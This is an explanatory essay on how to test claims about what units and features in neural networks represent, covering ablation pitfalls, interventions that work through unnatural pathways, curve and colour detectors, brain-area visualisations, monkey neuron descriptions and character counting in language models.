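The researcher could also raise the unit's activation on a picture of a sofa. If the network then output "beagle", the unit could produce that answer by itself. Joshi and colleagues point out that this kind of sufficiency doesn't imply that the network needs the unit to recognise a real beagle, because other units may do the same job.

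### Why an ablation can miss an important unit

Suppose instead that accuracy on dogs had stayed at 80 per cent. The researcher could not conclude that the network does not use the unit, because another unit may carry the same information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal case. An input X is 0 or 1, two parts A and B each copy it, and the output is

Y = A OR B

If we fix A at 0, B still produces the right answer, and vice versa. Testing one part at a time would suggest that neither matters, although fixing both at 0 destroys the behaviour. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output would return either A alone or B alone, and we could not use simplicity to choose between them.

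Different interventions distinguish the explanations. If we force A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1. If only B mattered, the output would stay 0, so that explanation is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves the one that includes both parts. We knew which interventions to try here, but finding them in a large network is much of the difficulty.

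In 2017, researchers found a single neuron in a language model that closely tracked the sentiment of a text. Two years later, according to Leavitt and Morcos, another group switched it off and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Redundancy may explain this. The result is compatible with the claim that the neuron carried information about sentiment, but not with the claim that the network depended on that neuron.

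Networks can also seem to compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after researchers knocked out one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between words), another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. The measured effect of the knockout therefore includes both the layer's normal contribution and how other layers respond to its absence.

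Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account of such repairs. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Many later parts of the network pushed against the core even when nobody had interfered with it. For such a part r, they found that

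contribution of r = own_r + γ_r · λ

where λ is the strength of the core's signal: 1 in the intact model, 0 when an intervention removes the signal, and −1 when it reverses the signal. If γ_r is negative, r is a counterweight.

For example, suppose the core adds 5 points in favour of the right verdict and a counterweight subtracts 2, in proportion to the core's signal. Together they contribute 3 points. Removing the core's signal also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the total falls by 3, not 5. The counterweight is following the same rule as before, although it looks as though something has made up 2 points.

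Of 81 later parts that the core could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core. Ahmad and colleagues had selected these parts for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values well. On this account, an ablation correctly measures what the network loses overall but can understate what the unit itself contributes. A report of an ablation should therefore say which of the two quantities it describes.

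Leavitt and Morcos point out that an ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit in place, so it can't show whether networks need to learn units like it. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on units that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks worked largely without such units, and some performed better. A unit can therefore be important in one trained network even though another network does the same task without a similar unit.

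### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Interventions can also produce the predicted effect by putting the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such states are common across a wide range of methods. Some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The departure from natural states is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use.

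Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models so that they would know when this had happened. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, which left the models' behaviour unchanged, but an intervention could activate them. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she", and an intervention succeeded if it switched the answer. If it no longer switched the answer once the researchers disabled the planted pathways, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

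Methods that search for the most effective intervention were especially prone to this. One of them, distributed alignment search, was tested on models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes got more than half their effect from those pathways. These figures exclude the best-hidden type of pathway, which never pushed any single unit outside its normal range.

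Two common measures of how far the altered activations were from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting these false successes on the pronoun task. Liu and Chen had better results with a different check. They restricted each unit after the intervention to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well for most planted pathways, but was unreliable for the best-hidden type, in which only the combination of values was unusual.

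In GPT-2 and Pythia models with nothing planted in them, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions failed this check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent failed on a grammar task when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The problem may be rare for simple interventions on some models, but the check would have missed the best-hidden pathways in these models too.

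The dog-head unit's activation is zero on most images, but zero may be unusual when the units for eyes and snouts are active. The researcher could repeat the experiment with activations from other photographs, including ones of similar scenes without a dog. If all the versions give the same result, an unnatural state is a less likely explanation for it.

Side effects are harder to exclude. Switching off the unit for cats and cars in InceptionV1 would probably harm both classes, but a researcher who measured only cats would miss the effect on cars. In the dog example, the average for other classes fell by one point, but cats and bears could have fallen much further. The control behaviours should therefore include the classes that would be affected if a rival label were correct.

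### Separating rival descriptions

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, fully meets all three standards. They use an invented example to show why reproducibility is not enough.

A model translates English into Spanish, where the word for "the" is masculine or feminine. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". It might represent "doctor", which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might represent "male", which would not be bias. Both descriptions fit the training sentences equally well, so repeating the study on similar sentences would support both again. Only new sentences,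 about female doctors or men in other jobs, can show which description is right.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking or weighing, but a magnet separates them. What we can identify depends on the tests available. Similarly, a thousand more photographs of furry dogs with visible heads would not show whether the dog-head unit responds to the head or the fur.

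The researcher therefore needs images in which head and fur come apart. Suppose they take 100 photographs of dogs and edit each in three ways, with these invented results:

| Image | Prediction of "dog head" | Prediction of "fur" | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with head and fur | Active | Active | 60 of 100 |
| Head kept, fur replaced by smooth plastic | Active | Inactive | 9 of 100 |
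| Head removed, furry body kept | Inactive | Active | 55 of 100 |
| Whole dog replaced by background | Inactive | Inactive | 7 of 100 |

Removing the fur lowers the number of images on which the unit fires by 51, and removing the head lowers it by only 5, so "dog head" is the wrong label. To check that traces of the editing aren't causing the drop, the researcher could use the same software to change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the collar. If the unit still fires on about 60 of the images, the editing itself makes little difference.

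The new label must also fit the earlier results. If 600 of the 700 images without dog heads show cats, rugs or dogs' bodies, and the 300 dog heads are all furry, then "fur" has a precision of 90 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for "dog head". If the new label is right, switching the unit off should also make the network worse at classifying cats and bears, which the researcher can check.

The tests so far have ruled out one alternative to "fur", but "fine parallel lines" would have passed all of them. Pictures of dry grass or combed wool might separate the two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit instead of choosing one. It adds that when some explanation fits exactly, extra tests can only shorten this list. Leaving candidates out from the start also shortens it, but then we have only assumed that the answer is unique.

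Even a long series of such tests mainly shows what the unit responds to. The tests also narrow down what the unit is for. If it ignores the heads of plastic dogs, detecting dog heads is no longer a plausible function. But we would still need a theory of content to decide whether its response to a spoon that looks like fur is a mistake.

### Is a useful explanation enough?

Some researchers object that these standards are too demanding. Advocates of pragmatic interpretability, including Neel Nanda, would judge work on a network's internals by whether it helps with a measurable task rather than by whether it uncovers what the parts represent. For example, engineers have used directions in a model's activations to make it refuse requests without proving that the directions represent refusal.

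The dog-head unit shows the strength of this view. Someone looking for photographs of dog heads would find 300 among the 1,000 images the unit fires on, compared with about 50 among 1,000 random images. The unit is equally useful for this search whether it responds to heads or to fur.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that predict success on that task but failure elsewhere. In a catalogue of fur coats, for example, the unit would fire constantly even though there were no dogs. A reader could have predicted this failure from the label "fur" but not from the measured figures.

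*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to the pragmatic view but argues that claims of usefulness must also be tested against a null model. If a unit finds 300 dog heads in 1,000 images and a program that looks for brown patches finds just as many, the unit has added nothing. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

Some uses also require different analysts to agree. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a company might include explanations of its model. Mahale proposes that such evidence is fit to file only if at least 80 per cent of the defensible ways to do the analysis, and preferably more, reach the same conclusion. In his study of circuits in GPT-2 small, the most common conclusion came from only 41 per cent of the analyses. The measure of success was the choice that most affected the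 conclusion, but pairs of analyses that used the same measure still disagreed 59 per cent of the time.

The pragmatic objection is right that many tasks don't require a claim about meaning. But a researcher who relies on this objection should report only what they measured. For example, they could report that images that activate a unit are six times as likely to show a dog's head as images in the whole collection. Calling it a dog-head unit also predicts how it will respond to fur coats and plastic dogs, and the unit's usefulness in one collection is not evidence for that prediction.

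## Which claims about meaning have passed strong tests?

The dog-head unit's results were hypothetical, but researchers have run the same kind of test on some real labels. The labels that have done best describe simple properties, such as curves, colours and the number of characters in a line of text.

### Curves in InceptionV1

The most thoroughly studied labels belong to ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues report that each unit responds to curves in a different orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to understand these units in a week but spent months studying them for *Curve Detectors* (2020).

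"Curve Detectors" splits the label "curve detector" into four claims. The first is that curves themselves activate the units, rather than something that accompanies curves. The second is that the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that they have no second, unrelated role, and the fourth is that together they cover every orientation.

Feature visualisation produced curves for every unit, even when the researchers rewarded variety in the images. If a unit had responded just as strongly to cars, a car should have appeared. Because these images reveal little about what activates a unit more weakly, the researchers also studied how unit 379 responded to photographs across its whole range of activation.

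Many of the photographs that activated this unit most strongly showed clocks, so "clock" was a rival label. To find out what in a photograph activated the unit, the researchers multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its weight. Apart from a constant, these products add up exactly to the unit's total before the ReLU, so this attribution needs no baseline. Feature visualisations of the contributing units showed curves.

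Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without a curve. Photographs that activated the unit strongly almost always contained a curve, but weak activations were less clear. The unit was active in 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the photographs that activated it.

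The researchers argue that an activation should count in proportion to its size:

contribution = activation × how often it occurs

An activation of 100 in one case out of 1,000 adds as much to the unit's average as an activation of 2 in 50 cases. Measured by their contribution to this average, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, because their attribution drawings revealed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had sorted as having none. They may be right, but someone who expects curves is likely to find them in such drawings. A second person who sorted the photographs without knowing the hypothesis would give a better estimate.

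Artificial curves gave clearer results because the researchers could set the orientation and radius exactly. The best ones activated units up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs, and colour made little difference. Straight lines also activated the units slightly, so the units might instead have been detecting any edge at the right angle. Artificial corners activated a unit when one arm lay along the expected curve, but the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc, which shows that the curvature itself matters. When they rotated photographs, one unit's activation fell as the next unit's rose.

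The artificial curves also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. The units also respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve, like the marks around a clock face, and the label "curve" doesn't predict this. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible explanations but find none clearly better than the others.

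In the next layer, a unit that looked like another curve detector had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Researchers who tested this unit only with curves would have misnamed it, just as researchers who looked only at photographs might have named unit 379 "clock".

*Curve Circuits* (2021) gives more detail on the hand-built replacement that Olah and colleagues had cited as evidence. The researchers set roughly 50,000 weights by hand. The artificial units matched the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but handled colours and textures less well. The account of the wiring therefore explains how the units respond to shape, but not all of their tolerance for changes in colour and texture.

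The same methods also work for a property nobody had expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond where a fine pattern on one side meets a coarse pattern on the other. They respond to this change even when there is no object boundary, which rules out the label "boundary detector". That label would fit many of the photographs because the change often happens at the edge of an object.

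### What sparse autoencoders changed

The claim that the ten units cover every orientation needed correcting. Cammarata and colleagues had already noticed gaps, which they thought "double curve" units helped to fill. These units respond to curves in two very different orientations.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers of the network and tested the resulting features with the same kind of artificial curves. Some features closely matched the known units. Others responded to curves in orientations that no single unit covered.

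One double-curve unit split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). When she trained SAEs with a stronger penalty on total activation, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and that of the single-curve features rose, as expected if she was right. She calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic study.

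Given Gorton's results, the network still seems to represent curves in particular orientations, as originally claimed, but some of these representations are directions across several units rather than single neurons. Researchers now measure tuning in this way in newer networks too. *IRIS* (2026) presents artificial patterns at different orientations to vision transformers and mainly analyses SAE features rather than single neurons.

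### Colour-selective units

Colour is easier to test than most properties because researchers can change it without changing an object's shape. *Color for object recognition* tested units in AlexNet and two VGG networks by taking the image patches that activated each unit most, dividing them into segments by colour, and varying the hue and intensity of each segment separately.

*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, combines several kinds of test. It requires an interpretation to be complete, falsifiable and relevant, which roughly means that it covers the unit's behaviour, makes predictions that could turn out wrong, and describes something that matters to how the network works. Interpretations of five units, across a ResNet50 and two vision transformers, met all three criteria.

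The study used artificial images, natural images, edited inputs and ablation. A hypothetical unit that detects red illustrates why all four are useful. Photographs of fire engines and strawberries might activate the unit because of their colour or because of the objects they show. A plain red square contains no object, so a strong response to it would count against the claim that the unit detects fire engines. Recolouring a fire engine blue tests whether its shape is enough to activate the unit without the colour. Ablating the unit tests whether the network uses it.

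The five units also differed in how they responded to colour. A unit could be excited by certain colours, suppressed by them, or bimodal, which is the study's term for a unit that is selective in both ways or for two ranges of colour. Dataset examples would be a poor guide to a unit that blue suppresses, because its top images could show almost anything that isn't blue. A label for such a unit also has to describe what suppresses it.

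These results show that some single units can be understood rigorously. They don't show how common such units are, since the researchers were looking for colour-selective units, and five units are a tiny fraction of those in three networks.

### Visualisations of known brain areas

Researchers themselves had to establish the right labels for curves and colours, but neuroscience already provides labels for areas of the human brain. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* takes advantage of this by visualising a network's predictions for seven visual areas, including the face area described earlier.

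The method looks for a still image that maximises

(average predicted activity in the target area) − (average predicted activity elsewhere)

with a small penalty to discourage fine patterns. The subtraction is necessary because images that activate one area tend to activate its neighbours. The method uses no image generator that could have added faces of its own.

The researchers ran the search five times for each area with the same settings. For V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the images were full of small edges, as decades of recordings would suggest. From V1 to V4, a later area, the patterns became larger and more organised, with V4's curves two to three times the size of V1's patterns. The images for MT, an area that responds to motion, contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the method could produce only still images.

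The exception was the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings. All five of its images showed parallel straight lines, and the paper does not describe them as scenes or architecture. Someone who didn't know the area's role might well have named it a line detector. Its images were also the most consistent of any area's, so getting the same picture on every run is weak evidence that a name based on that picture is correct.

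The numbers partly support the claim. Each image should activate its target area more than the other six, and five of the seven did. The image for V2 activated V1 slightly more than V2 (0.158 against 0.138), and the image for V3 activated V4 more than V3 (0.251 against 0.179). The paper mentions only V3 as an exception, but its figures include both.

For the face area, the best synthetic image had a predicted activity of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a drawing of one. The comparison is rough because it uses only one photograph and one drawing, but it suggests that the synthetic image contains something that raises predicted activity more than a normal face does.

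The main weakness is that the people who judged the images already knew what each area does. They also replaced one of the five face-area images in the published set with the clearest face the method had produced. In a stronger test, people who don't know which area each image came from would try to match all 35 original images to areas. Even then, the result would apply only to TRIBE v2. To learn about the brain itself, researchers would have to show the images to people in a scanner.

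### Written descriptions of monkey neurons

A description in words can be easier to disprove than a picture, because anyone can make new images from it and check whether the neuron responds as described. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested descriptions this way for 438 neurons in area V1 of macaque monkeys and 205 in V4. They used a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings to predict how strongly each neuron responds to an image.

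The twin predicted every neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. For each neuron, the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the 15 photographs that drew the strongest responses and summarised what they had in common. For neurons that are active even at rest, it did the same for the 15 that drew the weakest responses. Such neurons can have two kinds of selectivity, which *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes in macaques and mice.

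An image generator then made pictures from each description. Because words rarely specify exact positions and angles well, a program also shifted, rotated and rescaled each picture to get the most extreme response from the twin. As a control, the program adjusted random photographs in the same way. The table gives the percentage of neurons for which at least one picture reached the threshold, measured against responses to ordinary photographs.

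| Neurons and threshold | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, top 5 per cent of responses | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4, bottom 5 per cent | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1, top 5 per cent | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1, bottom 5 per cent | 56.6 | 23.5 |

With a stricter threshold, the top 1 per cent, the descriptions still succeeded for 84.4 per cent of V4 neurons, while the random photographs succeeded for none. The descriptions therefore contain information about what excites these neurons. They were worse at capturing what suppresses V1 neurons, perhaps because differences between fine patterns are hard to put into words.

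However, random photographs are a weak control. One V4 neuron was described as responding to a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye. Pictures of eyes also contain a round, glossy shape with a bright highlight, so they would activate a neuron that responded to any such shape. Pictures of polished black buttons would test this alternative explanation, but random photographs rarely contain one.

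The descriptions also seem to capture some of the differences between neurons. Lad and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of neurons responded, first to photographs and then to the generated pictures. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. When they shuffled the neurons' identities, the correlation almost never exceeded 0.03. If every description had merely produced a picture that excites most neurons, the real correlations should have been much lower.

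The same twin selected the photographs and evaluated the generated pictures, so a systematic error in the twin could affect both. Showing the pictures to the monkeys would settle whether such an error did.

### Counting characters in a language model

One of the best cases from a language model concerns line breaks. Some texts, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so its input does not directly give the length of a line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, nevertheless predicts the breaks.

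In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin", with the space before it, would bring the line to 46, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a method related to the sparse autoencoder, and found ten features whose activity depended on the number of characters since the last line break. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. As in the curve family, each feature covers part of a range and overlaps with its neighbours.

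The features might instead track how much room is left on the line. Distinguishing these explanations requires lines of different widths, because after 40 characters a 45-character line is almost full but a 150-character line has plenty of space. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They also separately identified other features that track the space remaining.

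A linear probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character count, which supports the claim that the model's activations contain information about the count. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers removed the directions along which the average activations varied most with the count. This made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

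They then replaced the count with a different one:

new activations = old activations − average for the original count + average for count c

If the count c is 20 in the "aluminum" example, the word should fit, and the model should no longer predict a line break. The label therefore predicts a specific change, not just a fall in accuracy. Replacing the count within just six dimensions of the activations changed where the model broke the line.

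Gurnee and colleagues also constructed "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism. These inputs are evidence about whether the features' function is to count. Each line has a correct character count that anyone can check, and the model's internal count can differ from it.

These interventions changed a whole set of directions at once, so they are good evidence that the directions together represent the character count. They did not change features one at a time, so the evidence for a single feature's label, such as "45 to 65 characters", is mainly when that feature is active.

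T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same features in models that anyone can download. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B was most active near position 62, and one in Gemma 2 9B near position 69. Gemma 2 9B predicted 77.9 per cent of line breaks correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted at most 19.7 per cent. The GPT-2 model whose activations T-Tech probed also had much weaker information about position. This pattern fits the idea that models use this information to break lines, but T-Tech made no interventions to test this.

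T-Tech also wrapped all its texts at 150 characters, so the number of characters since the last break and the number left before the limit always add up to 150. These tuning curves therefore can't distinguish between them. The automatic descriptions were often plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position.

### What the pictures contributed

Cammarata and colleagues write that they understood the basics of curve detectors "at our first glance", from feature visualisations and photographs. Months of further work confirmed the label, but also showed that the detectors are sensitive to tiny changes and respond to short perpendicular lines. The researchers got their hypothesis from the visualisations, along with some evidence that the detectors had no second, equally strong role. Most of the proof came from curves they drew themselves and from the hand-built replacement for the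 detectors.

The colour study relied on controlled images and ablation. The work on brain areas tested visualisation itself, using earlier neuroscience as the source of correct answers. In the language model, the researchers found the first counting features with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features excite or inhibit one another on a particular prompt. They used this attribution method to decide where to look, and their interventions showed what the features did.

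Feature visualisation produces images that are certain to activate a unit, even if the name someone then gives them is wrong. The monkey study almost reverses this order. Lad and colleagues started from the name, so if it was wrong, the images could have failed to produce a response.

Most of these successes concern properties that researchers can control exactly. They can draw a curve of known radius, fill a square with a known colour or count the characters in a line, so nobody has to judge whether the property is present. Objects are much harder to control. *LINE* (2026), a method that uses a language model to name units, reports that editing volcanoes or steam trains out of photographs reduced the activations of the two units with those labels almost to zero. This rules out labels for anything that stayed in the picture, such as the sky. But if the edit removed the steam along with the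 train, the test can't show whether the unit responds to steam trains or to clouds of steam.

Claims about abstract properties have been harder still to confirm. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested SAE features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few tokens associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, these insertions activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features. For the remaining features that depended on context, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. "Reasoning" was therefore the wrong label for many of these features, even though it fitted the texts that had suggested it.

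Researchers may be able to test object-detecting units more exactly than they usually have. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to produce pictures of dog heads from different angles. 3D software could also vary the head and the fur separately while keeping the pose and light the same. Researchers could then control the images used to test a dog-head unit nearly as closely as Cammarata and colleagues controlled their curves.
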